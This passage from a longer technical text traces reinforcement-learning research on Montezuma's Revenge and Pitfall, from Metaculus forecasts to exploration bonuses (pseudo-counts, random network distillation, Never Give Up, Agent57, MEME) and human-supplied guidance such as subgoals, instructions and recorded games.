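People who forecast AI progress also began using Atari games as a milestone. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked experts when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The question mentions Frostbite as a difficult case and does not name Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, but "all Atari games" includes both. In 2020, AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that the milestone had probably been reached.

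On 3 July 2017 Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and earn points for accuracy, opened the question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge*. Ninety people made forecasts before forecasting closed in August 2018, and their last estimate was June 2019. In November 2025 the page still showed no result, only a scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2030.

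The game then became part of a much larger question. In January 2020 a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a single system that could do several quite different things. An earlier version of the question, under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four conditions. The system must

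- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize,
- score at least 90 per cent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to,
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data,
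- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the usual 200 million. The agent that had seen 15 rooms in 2016 took 50 million frames. The condition also requires visiting all 24 rooms, which is a different goal from scoring high or finishing quickly. Reaching the last room ends the level, so a player who wants to see the other 23 on the same visit has to make detours first. The wording leaves unclear whether the system must visit all 24 rooms in one game or may do so over many games.

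An agent built only for Montezuma's Revenge wouldn't qualify, however well it explored. A single system must have all four abilities, and it should be able, for example, to report its progress in words and name the objects on the screen while it plays. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

On 30 October 2025, the estimate for this question was 17 October 2027, based on about 1,700 forecasters. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions on AGI showed 23 August 2028. Both dates are forecasts for a system that meets every condition in the question, not only the one about Montezuma's Revenge. Its developers must also demonstrate this or credibly claim it.

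Other Metaculus questions were only about Montezuma's Revenge. In *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, forecasters estimated the best score by January 2022 for a program without domain knowledge. Their median was about 81,000, and the answer was 43,800. In *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), the median forecast for February 2023 was 1.08 million, and the answer was 43,791. The record had apparently not moved in thirteen months. But it was already about nine times the human tester's average, so comparison with the tester was no longer much use for judging how good the best agents were.

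Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) limited learning to 30 minutes. At DQN's usual rate, an agent makes 27,000 decisions in that time, far fewer than random play needs on average to earn its first reward. In November 2025 the question was still open, and its 62 forecasters put the date at 29 April 2026.

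## The view that the score was right and exploration was missing

Many of the researchers who worked on these games had no quarrel with the score. They thought the agents never got far enough for the score to teach them anything, and they proposed adding an exploration bonus to get them there. In the notation of Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, an agent with a bonus trains on

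$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t,$$

where $r^e_t$ is the game's own reward (extrinsic), $r^i_t$ is the exploration bonus (intrinsic), and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. They train the agent on the sum but judge it by $r^e_t$ alone. The goal is still a high score, and the bonus is a way of getting to the points.

On this view, the exploration bonus should also be temporary. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual requirement that the bonus should help early in training and fade to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn about its environment, leaving only the game's reward.

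A designer could instead write rewards by hand for intermediate steps, such as reaching the rope or the second ladder. Burda, Edwards and colleagues argue in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that doing this for every task is often impractical. A novelty bonus uses no information about ropes or ladders, so the same formula can be applied to any game, but it requires a definition of "unfamiliar" that works for a program that receives only images.

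### Pseudo-counts

The simplest way to define a state's novelty is to count the agent's visits to it. If the agent has visited a state $N$ times, it gets a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is large for new states and shrinks with every return. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average over $N$ observations shrinks at the same rate. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, a bonus of this form provably limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

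Simply counting how often each screen has appeared doesn't work on Atari games, because almost every screen is new in some detail. If the skull in the first room is one pixel further left than ever before, the count for that screen is zero, and the hundredth walk across the floor would look as new to the agent as the first.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this in 2016 with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any screen based on the screens so far. Their simple model works pixel by pixel and ignores the order of the frames. It gives a fairly high probability to a screen that resembles many earlier ones, even if that exact screen has never appeared.

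To turn probabilities into counts, they look at the model just before and just after it trains on a screen $x$. Let $\rho$ be the probability of $x$ before and $\rho'$ the probability after. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ earlier sightings of $x$ among $\hat n$ screens in all, then one more sighting would add one to both numbers:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

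These are two equations with two unknowns. The first gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$, and putting that into the second gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

This $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. It is small when seeing a screen once raises the model's probability for it by a large proportion, which happens when the screen is unlike any before it, and large when seeing the screen hardly changes the model.

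For example, suppose Joe lands on the ledge beyond the rope, and the model gives the screen a probability of 0.0004 before training on it and 0.0005 after. Then

$$\hat N = \frac{0.0004 \times 0.9995}{0.0001} \approx 4.$$

The exact picture may be new, but the agent treats it as one it has seen about four times, because it has seen similar ones. The bonus is

$$r^i = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}},$$

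which here comes to about 0.025. The small constant 0.01 prevents a division by zero, and the 0.05 came from a rough search over possible values. The bonus falls quickly at first and slowly later:

| Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

The key in the first room is worth 1 under reward clipping, and a new screen is worth 0.5. The agent doesn't have to get past five obstacles by luck before it receives any reward, because it also earns some for reaching the rope, the ledge and the floor below.

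Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, where they could compare pseudo-counts with real ones. The game's chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000, and then did both again. By the end it had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was close to zero at the first crossing, grew roughly as the real count did, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the start. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them was also inaccurate. These errors matter little for a bonus that only has to be larger in places visited less often.

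With this bonus, DQN entered 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge instead of two. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the usual training length and well above the human tester's average. Some of this improvement came from a separate change to how the agent learns, which mixed into each target the discounted reward that the agent actually went on to collect in that game. This lets a late reward affect the values of early moves without the slow, step-by-step spread of ordinary Q-learning, and it improved results with and without a bonus. The room counts are therefore better evidence for the bonus than a comparison with DQN's old score of zero.

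Bellemare and colleagues suspected that a better density model would improve the results further. In 2017, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, by Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, replaced the simple model with a neural network called PixelCNN. According to Burda and colleagues, that work and several other follow-ups roughly matched the earlier result in Montezuma's Revenge but did not exceed it.

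### Random network distillation

Prediction error can also measure novelty. A neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so if it trains on everything the agent sees, a large error suggests that the agent is somewhere new.

Earlier researchers had mostly trained the network to predict the next screen. When the next screen depends on chance, the network keeps making errors however long it trains. An agent rewarded for those errors could stay in front of a television showing static and collect reward forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

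Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, avoided it in 2018 by choosing a prediction problem with a fixed answer. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first, the target $f$, has random weights that never change. It turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The second, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its squared error:

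$$r^i = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

When Joe first enters a room, the predictor has never trained on screens like these, so its output is far from the target's. Each visit adds training examples from the room, which shrinks the error and, with it, the bonus. Randomness in the target can't keep the bonus high, because the same screen always produces the same target numbers, and a network of the right size can in principle learn them.

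The bonus depends on the predictor not learning to copy the target on screens it has never seen. If it did, the bonus would vanish before the agent had explored anything. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The predictor was trained mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error was measured on fresh examples of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples rose, so ordinary training didn't teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus also jumped at sensible moments, such as when Joe passed an obstacle, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. In one game in which he crossed 17 rooms, the largest jump came when he first took a torch.

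The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like A3C, adjusts a policy directly. Burda and colleagues made it treat the two rewards differently when a game ends. The agent counts only the score it can earn before losing its last life, but it also counts bonuses it may find in later games. Otherwise it would avoid a risky jump towards an unknown room because the jump might end the game. If the score carried over in the same way, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game on purpose and do it again. The agent therefore estimates the two returns separately and adds them. It also discounts them differently, at 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. At 0.999, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps 37 per cent of its value, and using this higher factor for the score was enough to improve the agent's scores greatly.

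They trained on 128 copies of the game at once, with sticky actions, for 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. These were the average scores at the end:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| Human tester | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and occasionally finished it. A larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game averaged 10,070 points. For comparison, the same kind of agent scored 400 when given a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Sticky actions made it uncertain whether a step at the edge of a room would take Joe across, so the agent kept going back and forth between two rooms.

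The middle row of the table fits poorly with a simple version of the exploration view. An agent rewarded only with the score averaged about 2,500 points, and Burda and colleagues cite three other 2018 papers that reached a similar figure without any special exploration method. They conclude that the older agents' failure to leave the first room reliably was not necessarily a failure of exploration, since even random play gets out of the room once every few million steps. More experience, longer foresight and better use of rare successes seem to account for the first 2,500 points, and adding the exploration bonus more than tripled the score.

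Burda and colleagues also trained an agent with the bonus but without the score. It still found more than half of the rooms, and 21 in one run. In four of five runs its best result reached 6,700 points, because it got to new rooms by collecting keys and opening doors, which also earn points. But its scores were not consistently high, since an agent that isn't rewarded for score has no reason to fetch a key again once fetching keys has become familiar. This fits the exploration view, which assumes that the bonus leads the agent to the points and the score gives it a reason to keep collecting them.

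That division breaks down at one place on the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, and according to Burda and colleagues, any key opens any door but can be used only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving shut two other doors that are easier to find and would earn points at once. The score is slightly deceptive here, and the bonus for what might lie beyond the last doors was too weak to outweigh the immediate points. The agent finished the level only when it happened to have keys left over. Burda and colleagues say that their bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that stretch over a whole level.

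### Never Give Up

Agents trained with any of these bonuses still scored zero or below on Pitfall. A likely reason is that the bonuses fade. Once a screen is familiar, the agent has no reason to go back, even if there is something worth finding beyond it. The 2019 paper on Go-Explore, a rival method, made this criticism. Bellemare and colleagues had already noticed a related problem. Their density model learned much faster than DQN, so a bonus could disappear before the agent had learned how to collect it.

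In 2020 Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Never Give Up, an agent whose bonus combines two kinds of novelty and doesn't fade away.

Within-game novelty starts afresh with every game. The agent keeps a memory of the situations it has met since the game began, and compares each new one with the most similar entries:

$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(f(x), f_i)} + c}$$

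Here $f(x)$ is a compressed description of the current screen, the $f_i$ are its nearest neighbours in memory, and $c$ is a small constant. $K$ measures similarity, from nearly 0 for very different screens to 1 for identical ones, so the sum acts as a count of earlier visits in this game. If the memory holds four near-copies of the current screen, the bonus is about a half, and if it holds nine, about a third. The agent gets the same bonus for a screen it has visited in thousands of earlier games as for a new one, as long as it hasn't yet visited that screen in this game.

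Lifetime novelty covers the whole of training. The agent measures it by random network distillation, as a factor $\alpha$ that is above 1 where the predictor's error is higher than average. The full bonus is

$$r^i = r^{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}.$$

An entirely new place can multiply the within-game bonus by up to five. As the place becomes familiar, the factor falls to 1 but no lower, so the within-game bonus remains.

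The description $f(x)$ has to leave out changes that have nothing to do with the agent, or every flicker on the screen would count as new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained the network that produces it to predict the action taken between two successive screens. Anything the agent can't influence doesn't help with this prediction, so the description tends to omit it. They tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The agent with the trained description learned to search the maze branch by branch. With an untrained description, or with random network distillation alone, the agent learned only to avoid the walls, because even stepping back and forth between two squares kept producing new images.

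A bonus that never fades creates a difficulty for anyone who wants the score to remain the goal, because the agent will always be partly after something else. The solution was to train 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight for the bonus:

$$r_{j} = r^e + \beta_j\, r^i, \qquad \beta_0 = 0, \;\dots,\; \beta_{31} = 0.3.$$

The policy with $\beta_0$ maximizes only the score, and it is the one used for testing. The other policies explore, and their discoveries improve the shared network. The score-only policy also gives the most weight to distant rewards, with a discount factor of 0.997 against 0.99 for the most exploratory policy.

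Never Give Up is an extension of R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that learns Q-values from 256 copies of the game at once and has a built-in memory of the current game. The authors trained each agent for 35 billion frames, about 18 years of play, and averaged over three runs. Because they added the two kinds of novelty separately, their results show which of them matters in which game:

| Agent | Within-game novelty | Lifetime novelty | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
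|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | no | no | 2,300 | −3.5 |
| R2D2 with random network distillation | no | yes | 10,400 | −0.5 |
| Never Give Up, one policy | yes | no | 3,000 | 15,200 |
| Never Give Up, one policy | yes | yes | 8,700 | 9,400 |
| Never Give Up, 32 policies | yes | yes | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Human tester | | | 4,800 | 6,500 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, nearly all the gain comes from lifetime novelty, and the full agent did no better than R2D2 with random network distillation. In Pitfall, the gain comes from within-game novelty. Every agent that had it scored thousands of points, while the rest scored about zero. The paper describes its method as the first to get a positive score in Pitfall without human demonstrations, hand-made features or other privileged information.

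The layout of the jungle suggests why, though this is an inference from the scores. The trained agent crossed 14 screens before its first reward, and 46 in an average game. A lifetime bonus for the early screens wears off long before the agent reliably gets through all 14. After that, the agent has only the logs and holes to learn from, and it learns to stand still. A within-game bonus rewards the same 14 screens in every game, so running stays better than standing still for as long as it takes to find a treasure. The paper mostly discusses why lifetime novelty seemed to do harm. Many jungle screens look alike, so a new one adds little bonus, while the clock on the screen changes all the time and registers as new. Agents trained with random network distillation also tend to linger near dangerous objects, which hurts them in Pitfall. With three runs, and a spread of 9,400 around the best average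 of 15,200, the harm itself is uncertain, but the difference between zero and thousands of points is clear.

These results also help with the question of reward clipping. R2D2 and its descendants don't clip rewards. They compress large values with the function

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001\,x,$$

under which 5,000 points still count about eight times as much as 100. R2D2 without a bonus nevertheless stayed at zero in Pitfall. Clipping made things worse for the early agents, but removing it was not enough.

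In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the one rewarded only with points, which is hard to reconcile with the plan of exploring first and then pursuing the score. To get beyond about 16,000 points, an agent must go on to the second level, which takes a long series of moves that earn nothing at the time and that it sometimes can't undo. The exploratory policy went there because the second level was new. The score-only policy would have had to connect those moves with rewards very far in the future, and it failed to.

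### Agent57

Never Give Up beat the human tester in 51 of the 57 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first agent to do so in all 57. Agent57 keeps Never Give Up's bonus and family of 32 policies, with three main changes.

One is separate networks for the two kinds of reward. The Q-value of policy $j$ becomes

$$Q_j(x,a) = Q^e_j(x,a) + \beta_j\, Q^i_j(x,a),$$

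with one network for the score part and another for the bonus part. The authors show the benefit in an empty room with a single coin, where taking the coin earns 1 and ends the game. The score-only policy should go straight for the coin, and an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network struggled to represent both, and the heavier the bonus, the worse the score-only policy became. With two networks this hardly happened.

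The second change is a controller that decides which policy plays. Never Give Up gave all 32 policies equal playing time, regardless of how useful they were. In Agent57, each copy of the game has a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown rewards. Before every game it picks one of the 32 combinations of bonus weight and discount factor. It favours those that have recently brought high scores, but also tries neglected ones and sometimes chooses at random. Only the game score counts in this choice. If exploring leads to more points, the controller explores more. When exploring no longer helps, the controller turns to policies with a smaller bonus that give more weight to distant rewards. The discount factors now go up to 0.9999, at which a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps 90 per cent of its value.

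The third change is to train the network's memory on stretches of play twice as long as before.

Agent57 scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 in Pitfall, roughly two and three times the human tester's averages. It passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. The scores are generous because they are the highest averages reached at any time during training and because the games ran without sticky actions.

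Agent57 was less of a turning point for these two games than its reputation suggests. Never Give Up had already succeeded in Pitfall. A version of Never Give Up with separate networks but no controller scored 11,540 in Montezuma's Revenge and 15,195 in Pitfall, which is no different from Agent57 given the spread between runs. A version with the controller but without separate networks did worse, at 7,620 and 2,980. R2D2 with the controller but without any bonus scored 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0 in Pitfall, since choosing well among policies doesn't help if none of them finds a treasure.

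### Fewer frames

Agent57 needed 41 years of practice for a game that a person learns in an afternoon. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, cut this by a factor of 200, to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Its agent, MEME, still beat the human tester in all 57 games.

| Agent | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
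| Agent57 | 1 billion | 200 | 274 |
| MEME | 200 million | 2,863 | 574 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 12,437 | 46,735 |
| MEME, sticky actions | 1 billion | 9,429 | 7,821 |

MEME keeps the bonus from Never Give Up but learns faster from what the agent finds. Agents of this type normally compute their targets with an older copy of the network, which keeps training stable but slows the spread of value from a rare reward. MEME computes them with the current network, and skips an update if the estimate is already far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away. Removing this change hurt performance more than removing any of the others. MEME also uses each episode to train all 32 policies, not just the one that played it.

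So although the bonus was necessary for Pitfall, Agent57 needed much of its enormous amount of training because it learned slowly from what it had discovered. DQN had the same problem when its one record of the key was stored among a million others. The two games remained among the hardest even for MEME. At 200 million frames, the budget on which DQN scored zero, MEME still scored below the human tester in both, even though both were among the eight games used to tune its settings.

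With sticky actions, the agent's average Pitfall score of 7,821 was above the human tester's, but it came from five runs with a standard deviation of 16,816. One run at about 37,900 and four at about 300 would give these figures. Other mixtures are possible, but most of the runs probably found little or nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation was only 1,485, so the agent scored well above the human tester fairly reliably.

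### Newer bonuses

Later work has mostly tried to improve the novelty signal. In *Self-supervised Network Distillation* (2023), Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš keep the predictor from random network distillation but also train the target, so that the target's outputs distinguish situations better than a random network's would.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to an older idea, learning progress. If $e_n$ is the error of a prediction and $e_{n+1}$ the error after one more observation, the bonus depends on the improvement

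$$e_n - e_{n+1}.$$

Static on a television produces a large error that never shrinks, so the agent gets no bonus for watching it. The paper criticises within-game bonuses like the one in Never Give Up on similar grounds, because early in a game, when the memory is almost empty, they give large rewards for random or uninformative screens and waste experience on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the new bonus led to substantial game reward within 20 million steps, while the methods compared with it needed more than 40 million to reach similar scores. The bonus fell as the agent got used to the rooms it knew, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new part of the pyramid.

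Count-based exploration bonuses can still fail. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent earns the most from the pseudo-count bonus by watching a display that gives it no information.

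## The view that the score teaches too little and people must supply more

An exploration bonus treats all unfamiliar places alike. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent earns about as much bonus for first reaching a dead-end corner of the floor as for first reaching the ledge beyond the rope, which leads towards the key. The score doesn't distinguish the two places either, since both are worth 0 points. A person watching the game can tell at once which one is useful. Several research groups therefore gave their agents a training signal from people, in the form of places to reach, written instructions, recorded games or videos.

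### Rewarding something other than the goal

A reward usually does two jobs. The designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, pulled the two apart. They take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of environments and a measure of success $F$, which for an Atari agent could be the score. The agent trains on some reward $r$, which produces a history of behaviour $h$, and the designer measures the success of that history. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the most success on average:

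$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,F(h) \mid \text{the agent trains on } r\,\right]$$

Nothing in this definition makes $r^*$ the same as $F$. Whether they differ depends on what the agent can do.

A simple example is a corridor of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. The agent starts on square 0, can step left or right, and finds food on square 8. The designer wants it to reach the food quickly, so the obvious reward is 1 for the food and 0 for everything else. If the agent can plan only three steps ahead, every plan it can make from squares 0 to 4 earns nothing, so it moves at random there. It needs 30 steps on average to reach square 5, where the food comes within range, and 3 more to reach the food.

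If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every square the agent hasn't visited before, the best three-step plan from square 0 becomes going right three times, and the same is true on each later square. The agent arrives in 8 steps instead of 33. The designer's goal hasn't changed, but the agent achieves it better when trained on a different reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead would take 8 steps with the original reward alone.

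Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran a larger version of this. Their agent searches for worms in three dead-end corridors, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The extra reward is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it is higher for actions the agent hasn't taken there recently. For agents with a short planning range, the best mixture of this reward and the designer's sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. For agents that could plan eight or more steps ahead, no mixture beat the designer's reward alone.

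In another experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it saw the worm only when standing on the same square.

| Agent | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Rewarded with the best mixture | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

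The agent rewarded only for what the designer wanted did far worse than random movement. The best mixture gave the extra reward nearly seven times the weight of the reward for worms. The extra reward never faded, because new worms kept appearing and the agent had to keep searching for them. This goes against the usual rule that an exploration bonus should eventually disappear, and fits the later success of Never Give Up's permanent bonus in Pitfall.

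The extra reward can also be for something quite specific. In one of the simulations by Singh and colleagues, a creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counts as success, but the creature can't eat while it is thirsty, and a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The researchers tried 3,240 different rewards, and this one led to the most eating:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
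|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For a hungry creature, a drink reduces the penalty by 0.04 per step for about ten steps, or 0.4 in total, so the creature learns to drink without first having to connect a later meal to the drink. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Some of the other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the creature ate too little.

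Water in this simulation is like the ladders and the rope in Montezuma's Revenge, which are worth nothing in themselves but are necessary to the player. In a companion simulation, which resembles the game even more closely, food appears in boxes, but only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes from the beginning, so the agent had already learned how to get the food by the time it appeared.

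This is a good argument for changing the reward, but not necessarily for asking people to do it. The extra reward in the worm experiments is itself an exploration bonus. The argument also doesn't tell a designer which reward to use. Singh and colleagues found theirs by trying thousands and comparing the results, which takes little computation on a grid of 36 squares. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed a method that improves the reward step by step during the agent's lifetime. But any search that ranks rewards by the designer's objective needs some of them to produce different results, so it has no basis for ranking them if an agent scores 0 in Montezuma's Revenge under every reward tried so far. A person who knows the game can skip the search and set the ladder as a goal.

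### Subgoals chosen by hand

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) wrote an object detector for Montezuma's Revenge and made each object it detected, such as a ladder, a door or the key, a possible subgoal. Their agent has two DQN-type networks, a meta-controller and a controller. The meta-controller receives the screen and chooses an object. The controller receives the screen with that object's location marked and chooses joystick actions until the player's character reaches the object or dies, after which the meta-controller chooses again.

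The controller network is rewarded only when Joe reaches the chosen object, regardless of the score. The meta-controller network is trained only on the score, from which it learns which objects are worth choosing.

Subgoals help because they break up the product of chances that makes the first key so hard to find. If a route has $n$ obstacles and the agent gets past obstacle $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of attempts changes from

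$$\frac{1}{p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n} \quad\text{to about}\quad \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p_n}.$$

If an agent has one chance in ten of passing each of five obstacles, it needs 100,000 attempts on average to pass all five in a row. If it is rewarded for each obstacle as a subgoal, it needs only 50. The figure of 50 assumes that the agent masters each obstacle after a single success, which is far too optimistic for a neural network. But even if it needed a thousand successes per obstacle, that would take 50,000 attempts, half as many as a single success without subgoals.

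Splitting the agent into two networks has other advantages. The meta-controller treats a whole trip from one object to another as a single step, so the value of the key has to spread back over only a few choices. The controller also has a separate rate of random moves, called epsilon, for each subgoal, which falls as Joe reaches that subgoal more reliably. This lets the agent make fewer random moves on the ladders it has mastered while it keeps experimenting near the skull.

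Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the controller on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. The agent learned to reach the easy subgoals first, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and the key and the lower ladders later. By the end it scored about 400 points per game, compared with an average of 4.16 for the best earlier agent they cite, a large-scale version of DQN.

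Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, which used subgoals, scored about the same as Rainbow did a year later without them, though Rainbow trained for much longer. The subgoal agent also got no further than the first door. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that to play the rest of the game it would need a way to discover objects by itself, a short-term memory, and the ability to give up a subgoal halfway.

### Written instructions

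Kaplan and colleagues replaced the objects with English sentences. Their instructions for the first room begin with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". The ninth is to get the key, and the twenty-first takes Joe into the next room. The agent sees the current instruction along with the screen. When it completes the instruction, it earns a small reward on top of the score and moves on to the next one.

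The program needs a way to tell when Joe has completed an instruction. Kaplan and colleagues played through the game several times and wrote code that labelled each moment with the commands it satisfied, which gave them 15,000 training examples. They then trained two networks together, one to turn a pair of successive frames into a list of ten numbers and the other to do the same with a sentence. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results should give a positive number if the frames satisfy the sentence and a negative one if they don't.

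They first tried a simpler reward, given for reaching places they had marked by hand in the first room. The agent averaged 400 points and regularly left the room, but there were no marked places beyond it. With written instructions it scored 500 points after 10 million frames, while the best of seven other agents trained for that long scored 76.4. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500.

Sentences have an advantage over marked places because "climb down the ladder" applies in any room with a ladder. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues retrained the two sentence-matching networks without any frames from the second room. The networks made no more errors than before on test frames that included that room. From watching the agent train, the researchers also had the impression that it struggled with its first ladder but often managed later ones at the first attempt.

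The instructions may not have helped the agent explore further than an exploration bonus would have. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 pseudo-count agent, which had no instructions, reached rooms just as deep after 10 million frames.

In Breakout, they also tried giving the agent an extra reward for keeping the paddle under the ball. Combined with a penalty for losing a life, this more than tripled the agent's score early in training. But the ordinary agent caught up and was ahead by the end of training, since Breakout's frequent rewards were enough to learn from. This fits Sorg and colleagues' argument that an agent that can already learn from the designer's reward has little to gain from another.

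### Recorded games

People can also help without changing the reward, by showing the agent how to play well. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) adds recorded human play to DQN's replay buffer, in the same form as the agent's own records. The agent can therefore learn about the key before ever reaching it. New experience replaces the agent's older records, but never the human ones.

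Recorded human games alone don't seem to be enough. According to Hester and colleagues, Hosu and Rebedea had earlier mixed human games into an agent's replay buffer, and the agent did only slightly better than random play. One difficulty is that a good player tries very few of the possible actions. The agent has no data on the rest, so it may badly overrate them, and Q-learning spreads these errors to other states.

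Hester and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the person took, and $l$ is a margin, which is zero for that action and positive for every other. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the person jumped, and the network rates jumping at 0.2 and walking left at 0.4. If walking left is the highest-rated alternative, the term is $0.4 + 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The term falls to zero only when the network rates jumping at least 0.5 above everything else. The agent trains on the human games alone before it starts to play, so from its first game it more or less imitates the person. After that it also learns from its own games, with the score still as the reward.

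This agent scored 4,659.7 points in Montezuma's Revenge, close to the human tester's score, but only 57.3 in Pitfall, according to a table of earlier results in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018).

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, did much better in Pitfall with five recorded games. Their agent always draws a quarter of each training batch from the human records, and it applies the imitation term only to the best of the five games. To see how much a fixed quarter matters, suppose the five recordings hold 20,000 decisions, about 22 minutes of play, and the agent trains at DQN's rate. In a million decisions it would make

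$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4} \times 32 \times 0.25 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

draws from the recordings, or 100 for each human decision. DQN draws a record of its own about eight times and then loses it.

This agent scored 3,997 points in Pitfall, which Pohlen and colleagues describe as a new record, and completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike Hester and colleagues' agent, it also trained on unclipped rewards and used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, which required an additional term to keep training stable. Those changes could explain much of the progress in Montezuma's Revenge. They are less likely to explain the Pitfall score, because R2D2 scored about zero there with unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.997. But Hester and colleagues' agent also had recordings and gained almost nothing from them in Pitfall, so this agent probably needed both the recordings and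 the higher discount factor, which gives more weight to distant rewards.

Salimans and Chen also used a recorded game, but only to supply starting points for the agent, which then learned from the score alone.

### Videos

Recordings of this kind require a person to play on the researchers' own emulator, which stores every button press and every point. YouTube has many videos of good players playing Atari games, but they don't include the button presses. They also often have different colours, a different picture size, or text and faces laid over the game. Aytar and colleagues turned such videos into a reward.

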